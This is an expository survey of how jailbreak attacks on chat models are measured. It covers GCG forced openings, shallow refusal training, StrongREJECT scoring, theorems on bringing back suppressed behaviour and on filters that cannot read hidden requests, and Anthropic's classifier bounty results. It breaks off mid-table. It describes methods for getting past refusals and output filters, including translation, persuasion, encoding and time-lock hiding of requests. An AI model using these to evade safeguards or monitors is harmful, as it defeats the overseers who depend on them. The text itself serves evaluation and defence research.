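*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which the Generation Exploitation attack scored 89 percent on a Llama 2 chat model and GCG scored 31 percent. The first figure came from choosing the best of 392 replies to each request, and the second from a single reply. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98 percent of the time, so the gap is weak evidence of which attack is better.

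They then sent 160 plain requests, with no attack, to the smaller Llama 2 chat model and sampled 50 replies to each. At least one reply counted as a success for 83 percent of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had scored 88 percent on the same model, but that study used a different judge. In another experiment, the success rate for single replies stayed near 20 percent at all but the highest sampling temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 replies rose with temperature.

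If an attacker needs only one success, it makes sense to count a target as hit when any attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead measures reliability by requiring all $k$ attempts to succeed. Over ten attempts, an attack that works 90 percent of the time has a success rate of almost 100 percent under the first rule and 35 percent under the second.

The judge can change the result just as much. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeated plain requests had a 100 percent success rate when the check looked only for refusal phrases, and 50 percent when a language model judged the answers. An informal reading by hand gave 42 percent. Using the same judge for every model doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose two models each give harmful replies half the time. On the first, the judge catches 90 percent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 30 percent of harmless ones,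 so it reports 60 percent. On the second, it catches 76 percent and wrongly flags 16 percent, so it reports 46 percent. The judge is right 80 percent of the time on both models, yet the second appears safer. Checking for an exact match with the chosen output avoids this problem.

The targets themselves need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from the earlier study and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case.

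A report therefore has to state at least the following for others to compare its success rate with theirs:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Target set | The number and source of the targets, how long they are, and why the model should not produce them |
| Access | Whether the search used weights and gradients, token probabilities or only replies, and what it knew about the defense |
| Permitted inputs | Which text the attacker controlled, its maximum length and alphabet, whether it could contain the target, and the exact system prompt and template around it |
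| Search budget | Queries, computing time or human hours per target, including any spent on training an attacker |
| Decoding | Greedy or sampled, with the temperature and the maximum length of the reply |
| Success rule | Exact match, overlap or a judge, with the judge's error rates on each model and attack |
| Repeated runs | The number of searches per target and replies per prompt, whether one success was enough, and how much the result varied |

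If the search found nothing, the report should also give the number of independent trials, the upper bound that follows from it, and the share of known solutions that the same search can find.

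## Refusals: forcing the first words of a reply

To test for an exact match, an evaluator must write down the target string in advance. A forbidden request doesn't supply one, because the attacker doesn't know the answer and many different answers would do. Researchers therefore target only the opening of the reply, a short phrase of agreement such as "Sure, here is," and search for text that, when added to the request, makes the model begin that way. The model is then expected to supply the rest.

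Forcing the first words of a reply often works, and there is good evidence about why. But a model that agrees to answer may still not give a useful answer. In one recent comparison, an attack had a success rate of 96 percent when replies were checked for refusal phrases, but only 3 percent when they were checked for useful content.

### Why an opening is enough to search for

Zou and colleagues used such openings for AdvBench's Harmful Behaviors, the 520 requests that a chatbot should refuse. GCG targets the opening in the same way that it targets a forbidden sentence. The success rule then applies to the rest of the reply, which the search did not score.

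An opening has only a few tokens, so it is easier to force than a whole answer, and the evaluator doesn't have to write a harmful answer for every request. Write $x$ for the input, $o$ for the opening and $r$ for a harmful continuation. Then

$$p(o, r \mid x) = p(o \mid x)\; p(r \mid x, o)$$

Refusal training can lower the probability of the opening or the probability of the continuation given that opening. If it cuts the first to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.6, the harmful reply has a probability of 0.0006, or about one in 1,700. A prompt that raises the first to 0.95 makes the probability of the harmful reply 0.57 without changing the second. If training had also cut the second to 0.03, the same forced opening would lead to a harmful reply less than 3 percent of the time.

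### Evidence that safety training is shallow

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that training mostly lowers the first factor. They compared the seven-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with their base models. They tested the models on the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI and used GPT-4 to judge the replies.

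The refusals were very uniform. Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time. The researchers then made the base models, which had no safety training, start their replies with refusal openings like these. The Llama 2 base model's rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6 percent to 2.1 percent when its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot." For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. Base models learn from ordinary text that people who start by declining seldom go on to comply, so training can make a model mostly safe by changing the first few words of its replies.

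To test whether training had taken this shortcut, the group compared each chat model's next-token probabilities with its base model's at every position in a harmful answer. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Some of this may come from chat training in general, because it also changes how replies to harmless questions begin.

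A more direct test supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer and let the chat model continue. Llama 2 almost never produced harmful content when it wrote the whole reply itself, but it did so 42.1 percent of the time after 5 supplied tokens, 51.5 percent after 10 and 57.0 percent after 40. This supports the assumption behind agreeing openings, although the supplied tokens came from actual harmful answers and probably have a stronger effect than a bare "Sure." Even after 40 tokens, the model did not produce harmful content in about 43 percent of cases.

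Further training gave similar evidence. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful questions with answers. Six small updates raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5 to 87.9 percent, and its predictions for the first few tokens of a reply changed most. When they repeated the training with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens and a weak one on later changes, the rate ended at 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent without the penalties.

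Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training examples. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning has the same gap because it scores the model's own replies. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces the bad beginnings it would need to learn to recover from.

### Training a model to recover

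The researchers propose training the model on the missing examples, to teach it to stop partway through a harmful answer. They used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. Half the time the refusal came at once, and otherwise it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also included harmless requests with the model's original replies, to keep its other behavior the same. The table shows the share of harmful replies from the Llama 2 chat model before and after this training.

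| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

On a general test of helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

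The repair brought the rate below 5 percent when harmful text was already in the reply, as in the training examples. Its effect was largest when the sampling settings were varied on MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful requests. GCG still succeeded nearly one time in five. Searching for an agreeing opening is a poorer test of the repaired model than of the original, because the repair weakens the link between the opening and what follows. An adaptive search that aimed at a longer stretch of compliant text might do better.

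*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe replies, up to position 128. In total, its method suppressed them about three times as much as standard DPO, the preference training described earlier. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with DPO and 9.0 with the new method. The DPO figure suggests that standard training has some effect well past the opening, though apparently too little to stop a reply already under way.

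Even while continuing a harmful reply, a model may also have the information it needs to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the formatting tokens that normally open the model's turn, inserted them at various points in a reply, and examined the model's internal activations there. A simple linear classifier could use these activations to tell harmful replies from harmless ones, more clearly the further the reply had gone. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the reply.

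### When the next sentence takes it back

Geiping and colleagues forced several chat models to open their replies with a profane phrase, using prompts of 8 or 16 tokens. In one printed example, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced the phrase, then apologized and declined to comply. The attack still scored 100 percent, because the score measures only how much of the target appears. The 13-billion-parameter version followed the phrase with a reminder that this was "a safe and respectful space," in an attack that scored 43 percent. Another model, InternLM-20B, then treated the phrase as English slang to translate into Danish.

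When the target is profanity, the forced words are themselves the harm, and an apology afterwards may not help the company whose chatbot produced them. An attacker who wants instructions needs what comes after the forced words, so a reply that agrees and then declines is useless to them, even though the search has produced its target text.

Geiping and colleagues also did the reverse, searching for text that would make Llama 2 refuse whatever came before it. They found prompts that produced its standard refusal. Several of these prompts mention weapons or other dangerous subjects among the stray symbols, so the refusals are to be expected. But the results show that an attacker can use refusal training to block honest requests, so counting refusals isn't a reliable way to measure how well a model resists hostile input.

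### Agreement without useful content

A model may also agree to a request, never retract that agreement, and still say nothing useful. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an attack on GPT-4 that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a published success rate of 43 percent. The full replies were mostly vague or incoherent.

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" introduced a benchmark, StrongREJECT, with 313 forbidden questions in six categories. It includes only questions that the major companies' models refused and that had checkable answers, so a grader could tell whether a reply contained real information. AdvBench was compiled less carefully. By the paper's count, 24 of its 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions.

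In StrongREJECT's scoring, a language model decides whether a reply refuses and rates how specific and how convincing it is. Each rating goes from 1 to 5, and the software rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The score is

$$(1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply that doesn't refuse, with ratings of 2 for specificity and 4 for persuasiveness, gets $(0.25 + 0.75)/2 = 0.5$. An agreeable reply with no content gets zero, the same as a refusal.

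To check the scoring, five people rated 1,361 replies from four models under 17 attacks. The researchers compared these ratings with nine automatic methods, five of which appear in the table. Attack success is scored from 0 to 1, and a positive bias means the method overstated it. The last column shows how well each method's ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

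| Method | Bias | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 rating of harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The search for refusal phrases gave scores that were off by nearly half the scale. Its negative agreement is a bigger problem for research, because a team using it to choose among attacks would tend to prefer the less effective ones.

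Souly and colleagues suspected that attacks which overcome refusals also make models less capable. If a model that refuses scores poorly under attack, it could be either unwilling or unable to answer, so they ran 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. The attacks that best stopped other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They found the same pattern when they applied the attacks to harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. An evaluator who measures only willingness will therefore tend to favor attacks that make answers worse.

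Most of the 37 attacks scored poorly, but a few did well. On GPT-4o, the best single attack averaged 0.74, and choosing the highest-scoring attack for each question afterwards raised the average to 0.95. Taking the highest of 37 scores favors answers the grader overrated, so 0.95 is probably somewhat too high. Even so, it is strong evidence that GPT-4o's refusals were not robust.

### Refusal phrases as a success rule

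*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* repeated the comparison in 2026 with eight attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and the newer Qwen3-8B, using 50 AdvBench requests per model. The researchers counted successes once by the absence of refusal phrases and once with a Qwen3 judge that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. The percentages below are averages over the three models.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Judged useful |
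|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (another model revises the request) | 91.3% | 20.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 26.7% |
| PAP (persuasive rewording) | 62.0% | 52.7% |
| Plain request, no attack | 12.7% | 8.0% |

Of the eight attacks, translation ranks first under the first rule and last under the second. In 31 of the 50 replies chosen for Vicuna, the model translated the request back into English. It didn't refuse, but apparently only because it treated the message as a translation exercise.

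GCG is the fixed-target search in this table. It could choose 20 tokens and try 512 candidates in each of 250 rounds, or 128,000 candidates per request. It removed the refusal phrases in two thirds of cases but produced a useful answer in only about a quarter. On Vicuna, the judge found 34 percent of replies useful with GCG, compared with 24 percent with no attack. The gain was larger on the other two models, where plain requests never succeeded.

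The phrase rule can also miss real successes. According to the judge, PAP got useful answers from Vicuna on all 50 requests, but only 46 passed the phrase check. For each of the other four, every reply contained a listed refusal phrase, but the judge considered at least one reply useful. A model can evidently express reluctance and then comply.

An attacker or evaluator who searches for prompts that produce replies without refusal phrases will run into the same problem. The search can succeed without getting an answer, because a polite refusal in unlisted words, a translation and nonsense all count as success. An agreeing opening is a better goal because it at least points the reply toward compliance and can be scored token by token. Neither goal should be used to decide whether the attack succeeded, since that requires a judge that reads the whole reply. The accuracy of the judge in this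 comparison was not independently checked.

### Can training ever remove a behavior?

According to a theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), if training makes a behavior rarer without removing it, then roughly speaking, a long enough prompt can bring it back. This appears to contradict the idea that training on later tokens might fix refusals that depend only on the first few tokens of a reply.

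They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part $P_-$ and a well-behaved part $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad part before any prompt, which safety training is supposed to make small. Every sentence has a behavior score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem assumes that the bad part's average score stays at or below some negative number $\gamma$ whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the average divergence between the two parts' predictions for the next sentence exceeds a fixed number $\beta$, however many sentences of $P_-$'s text came before.

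Given a prompt $s$, the odds that the model is now behaving like its bad part are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

This is Bayes' rule. A prompt written in the style of the bad part is more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, so it raises the odds. Each further sentence multiplies them by a factor of about $e^\beta$, and this eventually overcomes any starting weight above zero. For any small $\epsilon$, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, with a length in sentences of

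$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

If $\alpha$ is one in a billion, $\beta$ is 5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the formula gives 4.9, so five sentences are enough. If better training makes $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only about 1.4 more sentences. Generating $n$ replies and showing only the best-behaved one raises the required length by $\ln n / \beta$ sentences, also about 1.4 for a thousand replies. A protective system prompt helps more, because the required length grows in proportion to the length of that prompt.

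Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-13B-Chat. They couldn't extract a bad part from the model, so they trained a copy to express the opposite of a trait such as agreeableness and used its text as the prompt. A few sentences changed the chat model's behavior, roughly as their formula predicted, and a protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The tests measured attitudes, so they don't show that the same prompts would make the model answer forbidden requests.

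### Objections to the assumptions

The mixture assumes very little, since any probability distribution can be split into two. The proof depends on the conditions placed on the bad part. If a model adds an insult with probability one in a million after any text, training has not removed the behavior, but no prompt can make it more frequent. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it has no part that keeps insulting people once it has started. "Any behavior with a nonzero probability" is therefore too broad a summary of what Wolf and colleagues proved.

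Recovery training targets the same condition. If a model reliably returns to refusing after some harmful text, then harmful text in the prompt is no longer good evidence that more will follow, and no persistently bad part remains for the prompt to strengthen. Qi and colleagues' repaired model fell well short of this, but their result suggests that training can change more than $\alpha$. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training may also have the opposite effect. Their estimate of $\beta$ was about five times higher for the chat model than for its base model, which would make the bad behavior easier to bring out even if training had made it rarer.

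The theorem also covers only the next sentence, as the paper acknowledges, so it can guarantee an offensive remark more easily than a page of correct instructions. It doesn't address whether an attack damages the model's abilities. It assumes a true behavior score for every sentence, and nobody has such scores. Its prompts come from the bad part of the model, which an attacker can't access directly, although the experiments suggest that a trained imitation of that part can supply them instead.

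### A proposed measure of the remaining safety margin

In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (EACL 2026), Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues try to measure a model's margin of safety before anyone attacks it. They describe safety training as optimizing for a reward $R_{\text{safe}}$ and an attack as optimizing for an opposing reward $R_{\text{unsafe}}$. In their prompt attacks, $R_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the log-probability of a chosen reply, the same quantity that GCG increases.

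Their measure, the Safety-Net, compares two imaginary models. One, $\pi_{\text{unsafe}}$, pursues the unsafe reward without restriction. The other, $\pi_{\text{algo}}$, also pursues it, but starts from the safety-trained model and pays a penalty for moving away from it. The Safety-Net for a prompt $x$ is the difference in their average unsafe rewards:

$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{unsafe}}}[R_{\text{unsafe}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{algo}}}[R_{\text{unsafe}}]$$

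A small value means that an attacker who starts from the safe model can get nearly everything that an unsafe model would give. Nobody can compute these ideal models exactly, so Beetham and colleagues prove an upper bound. Let $d(y) = R_{\text{unsafe}}(x,y) - R_{\text{safe}}(x,y)$ for each possible reply $y$. Then

$$\Delta(x) \le \max_y d(y) - \min_y d(y)$$

Suppose there are two possible replies, a refusal and a harmful answer. The safety reward is 1 for the refusal and 0 for the harmful answer, and the unsafe reward is the reverse. The differences between the two rewards are −1 and 1, so the bound is 2. If the two rewards are identical, the bound is zero and the model has no margin.

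An upper bound can only show that the margin is small, though Beetham and colleagues treat a higher bound as a sign of a safer model. In the example, both averages lie between 0 and 1, so the margin can't exceed 1 and a bound of 2 is uninformative. The bound also depends only on the rewards, so two models trained toward the same reward would get the same value even if one had learned to refuse much better. The researchers report that the measure correlated with attack success in proof-of-concept experiments. That would make it a useful warning during training, when there is no finished model to attack, but the finished model would still need to be tested with attacks.

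Their own attack succeeds more often when it gets more tries. A small model writes additions to a request, and the attack counts as a success if any of them works. Averaged over six models, it succeeded 32.7 percent of the time with one try, 60.0 percent with ten and 79.5 percent with a hundred. GCG reached 86.4 percent with a single prompt, but took about 15 minutes to find it, while each try in their attack took less than a tenth of a second.

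### Refusal rates on newer models

Of the three models tested in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Qwen3-8B is the best guide to recent small open models. It gave no useful answer to any of the 50 plain requests. When the requests included an attack, its rate of useful answers depended heavily on the attack method.

| Attack on Qwen3-8B | Budget per request | Judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 reply | 0% |
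| DeepInception (fixed fictional template) | 1 reply | 50% |
| AutoDAN | 100 rounds of 256 candidates, then 1 reply | 46% |
| PAP | 5 reworded requests | 36% |
| GCG | 250 rounds of 512 candidates, then 1 reply | 28% |
| PAIR | up to 9 replies | 20% |

With only 50 requests, each figure near the middle of the scale is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so the order of the top few is not settled. The true rate for the first row, which shows zero, could be as high as about 6 percent. But that row still clearly differs from the others, and the difference appeared with a fixed template that required no search.

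GCG's middling result doesn't show that forcing an opening has stopped working, because a low rate under one search method can reflect training against that method's typical prompts. Souly and colleagues found that GCG's prompts did well on GPT-3.5 Turbo but poorly on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 70B, and they suspected that developers had trained the newer models against such strings. More natural attacks did better on the same models. The best investigators that Burzyński and colleagues trained succeeded about 60 percent of the time on two larger open models.

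### Reading a forced-opening rate

An evaluator can avoid much of this confusion by reporting separately how often the search forced the opening and how often a useful answer followed. Suppose that in a test of 100 requests, a search forces the opening 90 times on one model and 30 times on another, and gets 27 useful answers from each. Both models have an attack success rate of 27 percent, but the first usually recovers after agreeing, while the second nearly always gives a useful answer. If those proportions held, a search that always forced the opening would raise the rate to only 30 percent on the first model but to 90 percent on the second.

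A high rate of forced openings shows that hostile input can stop a model from opening with a refusal, but the danger depends on what the model writes next. A low rate is reassuring only if the search was strong and the model doesn't comply using different wording. A model that repeats one of AdvBench's forbidden sentences word for word, such as a threat, has failed to refuse that sentence. This is weak evidence that it would answer a request for dangerous instructions, because the attacker would then need information that isn't already in the prompt.

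## Output filters: when a second program reads the reply

In the experiments described so far, an attack succeeded as soon as the model wrote the target text. A company that runs a chatbot can put an output filter between the model and the user to block forbidden replies that the model writes. The filter is often another language model trained to classify text. Some services also have an input filter, which checks the user's message before the model answers.

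### Two conditions at once

Let $G$ be the set of replies that serve the attacker's goal. Against a model alone, the search needs an input $x$ whose reply $y$ is in $G$. With a filter in place, the same reply must also pass the filter:

$$\Pr[\text{success} \mid x] = \Pr[y \in G \mid x] \times \Pr[\text{pass} \mid y \in G,\, x]$$

Suppose one prompt gets the wanted reply 60 percent of the time and the filter misses 5 percent of those replies, so the attack succeeds 3 percent of the time. A second prompt gets the wanted reply only 20 percent of the time, but in a form that the filter misses half the time, so it succeeds 10 percent of the time. A search against the model alone would rank the first prompt higher, although the second succeeds more than three times as often against the whole system. Evaluators therefore have to run the search against the model and filter together.

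The filter also makes searching harder. GCG measures its progress by the rise in the target's probability, but a filter that only passes or blocks a reply provides no such measure.

Prompts that get past a filter may still fail to get the answer the attacker wants. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested each layer of an Anthropic system on a sample of prompts that human attackers had written against it. The prompts succeeded about 16 percent of the time on a model with no safety training and 14 percent on one trained to refuse. An input filter cut the success rate to 2 percent, and adding an output filter cut it to 0.5 percent. The researchers think the starting rate was so low because the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters, so even an unprotected model often gave an answer they couldn't use.

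### Why a fixed string misleads

A fixed string is a poor target for testing a filtered system, because a filter that has the string on a list can block it with a simple comparison. Li and colleagues' investigator made Llama-3.1 8B produce 98.8 percent of the AdvBench strings. A filter with a list of all 574 strings would reduce that to zero and almost never block anything else, so the original figure overstates the danger to a system with such a filter.

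If a filter blocks only a list of exact strings, an attack success rate of zero would be misleading, because the same content can be worded in many ways. A filter that blocks "Bananas float" will pass "A banana stays on top of the water." If a sentence has five places where any of three wordings would do, it has 243 versions, and the list contains only one. A list is more useful when the attacker needs exact characters, as with some malicious commands, although many commands also have equivalent forms.

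Filters for dangerous content also don't block target outputs such as "Hacked" or a recommendation for the wrong product, which appear in the prompt injection tests, because nothing in those words is forbidden. To stop such an attack, a filter would have to detect that the reply no longer serves the user's request.

Sharma and colleagues therefore defined success by content. They put each forbidden question to a model without safety training and had a language model list the key facts in the answers. A reply to an attacker earned points for each of these facts it contained. In the main test, the reply counted as a success if it scored at least half the average for answers from the model without safety training. This method accepts any wording, but it brings back the grading errors that exact match avoids.

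### Can a filter judge meaning from text?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish syntactic filters, which check the text for patterns, from semantic filters, which check its meaning. They argue, with two proofs, that no semantic filter can be fully reliable.

The first uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no procedure can always decide, from a program's text, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter that had to separate harmful programs from harmless ones would therefore sometimes be wrong or fail to finish. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. They point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too. The theorem only rules out perfect sorting. A filter that blocked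 every program it could not verify as harmless would let no harmful ones through, but it would also block a lot of useful code.

The second proof applies to replies of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
- The filter sees only the reply and does not know which code the user can undo.
- A forbidden text remains forbidden when it is in a code that the user can undo.

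In a simple example, only four replies are possible. A and B are permitted, and C and D are forbidden. If the user and the model have agreed to write A for C and B for D, a permitted reply may carry a forbidden meaning, so the filter must block A and B too. Since any permitted reply could stand for a forbidden one under some code, the filter has to block everything or nothing.

This conclusion follows only if the filter must block any text that could carry a forbidden meaning. A real filter can instead estimate how likely a text is to carry one. The attacker also has to choose a code before knowing the answer, and a general-purpose code often produces odd-looking text that a filter can be trained to block.

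The model may also make mistakes when it writes in code. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on multiple-choice science questions under two attacks that disguise the conversation. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one attack and 32.3 percent with the other. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent. Some disguises reduce accuracy much less than others, so an attacker may find one that keeps most of the model's ability.

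Glukhov and colleagues add that their second proof does not cover filters that read the request and the reply together, because such a filter may be able to identify which code the user asked for. They note that an attacker can still ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards, and a filter that checks one conversation at a time can't check the combined result. The attacker has to know which pieces to request and how to combine them, which may take much of the expertise they hoped to get from the model.

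They conclude that developers should treat filtering as a computer security problem. One proposal is to control which tools and data a model can reach after it has read untrusted text, so that a missed attack does less damage.

### Requests that a weaker filter can't read

In July 2025, Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no input filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof hides a harmful request inside an innocent prompt and locks it with a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.

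An attacker can hide a request in a prompt's random choice of words. Suppose a language model is writing an innocent prompt and has four equally likely next words. Two random bits decide which one it uses, with 00 for the first, 01 for the second, and so on. Anyone who has the same model can recover the bits from the chosen word. The attacker replaces the random bits with an encrypted request. Well-encrypted text looks random, so the prompt looks like any other innocent prompt.

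The key to the encryption is the answer to a time-lock puzzle, which takes a set number of steps to solve. In a tiny example, the solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by 77, and repeats until they have squared ten times. The remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. The puzzle's maker can take a shortcut because they know that 77 is 7 times 11. They multiply 6 by 10, each one less than a factor, to get 60, divide $2^{10}$, or 1,024, by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and calculate $2^4 = 16$. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find the two factors or to skip steps. The attacker can therefore make a puzzle quickly, while the model needs a long time to solve it and a filter that runs for much less time can't finish.

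The theorem shows that such models exist, and its proof uses one built for the purpose. That model decodes every prompt it receives, tries to solve the puzzle and follows any request it finds. An ordinary chatbot would just answer the innocent question. Ball and colleagues concede that the construction is contrived, but they note that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. Two further theorems cover filters with far more computing time, but they require either a secret key shared by the model and the attacker or a public key for the model.

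### What the theorem proves about outputs

Ball and colleagues prove a separate result for output filters. For any model, they construct a second model and a measure of harm such that the second model's replies are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's replies. This holds even if the filter sees both the prompt and the reply and runs for longer than the model. The result is stronger in both respects than the one about prompts, and it covers the kind of filter Glukhov and colleagues left out.

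The measure of harm is as artificial as the model. Each reply contains a hidden puzzle and counts as harmful because of the message locked inside it. Real dangerous instructions have to be readable by the person who will follow them, so a filter can usually read them too. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. Their result matters more when the harm lies in consequences that are hard to foresee, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

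These proofs rule out a guarantee that a filter will always work, but they don't show that a deployed filter is easy to beat. The same is true of a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), he showed that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt defeats it, but the proof gives no method for finding that prompt. In practice, Vassilev aims to make the search require more resources than attackers have.

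The difference in ability between model and filter also matters outside the proofs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 leading systems. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it can use a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not understand.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of a filter under attack, though it built the filters and ran the tests itself. Its Constitutional Classifiers start from a "constitution," a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits high-school chemistry and forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests and replies of each kind, and software translates, rewords and disguises them. Anthropic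 then trains one classifier on the requests and another on the replies.

After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the filter stops the reply. Users can read an answer as the model writes it, but the filter can't take back text they have already seen.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions in 2025. Human attackers tested only the first, a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 attempts they reported got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model,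 although nine got it to answer more than six. Some of these high scores came from long replies that earned points without being very useful.

The prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so it was not fit for release. A filter that strict will stop many attacks simply because it blocks so much traffic overall.

The second version used smaller classifiers and covered chemical weapons. It blocked 95 percent of automated attacks of kinds left out of its training, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model. When the researchers applied the same method to the prototype's broader list of weapons, the system refused about 1.74 percent of ordinary traffic.

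The prototype filter withstood thousands of hours of human attack, but its successor was the one that refused only 0.38 percent more conversations, and that filter had faced only a fixed set of attacks, with no adaptive search. It would therefore be wrong to credit both results to one filter.

### The 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack a system with a low refusal rate. They replaced the separate classifiers for requests and replies with an "exchange classifier," which reads each reply together with the request. This made attacks harder but used 50 percent more compute than the previous system.

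The filter uses a linear probe as a first check to reduce computation. The probe takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, which the model has to calculate anyway. It checks every conversation and passes about 5.5 percent to a separate classifier, and the final decision combines both scores. Part of the filter is therefore inside the model, whereas the theorems concern filters that have no access to a model's internals.

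For each system, the researchers counted serious breaches. A serious breach was a single attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| System | Serious breaches | Attempts | Breaches per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost, compared with the first row | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100% | 0.073% |
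| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last system uses about 29 times less computing than the older system in the first row. Anthropic's figure of 40 times is in comparison with the exchange classifier.

The evidence that the last system is more robust is weaker. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 breaches on average, but there would be one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. At the rate of the two-classifier system in the third row, there would be one or none about half the time. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent. The last system has clearly kept up with its predecessors while using a fraction of the computation, but a single breach is too little data to show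 that it is safer.

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking this last system, and nobody found a universal jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. But such filters do fail. Attackers found universal jailbreaks for the first two systems in the table, experts outside the bounty program found some for the third, and in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

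### Why most alarms are false

Small differences in the refusal rate matter because hostile requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 harmless requests and 10 hostile ones. Its filter raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the harmless requests and detects 95 percent of the hostile ones.

| Type of request | Number | Share that sets off an alarm | Alarms |
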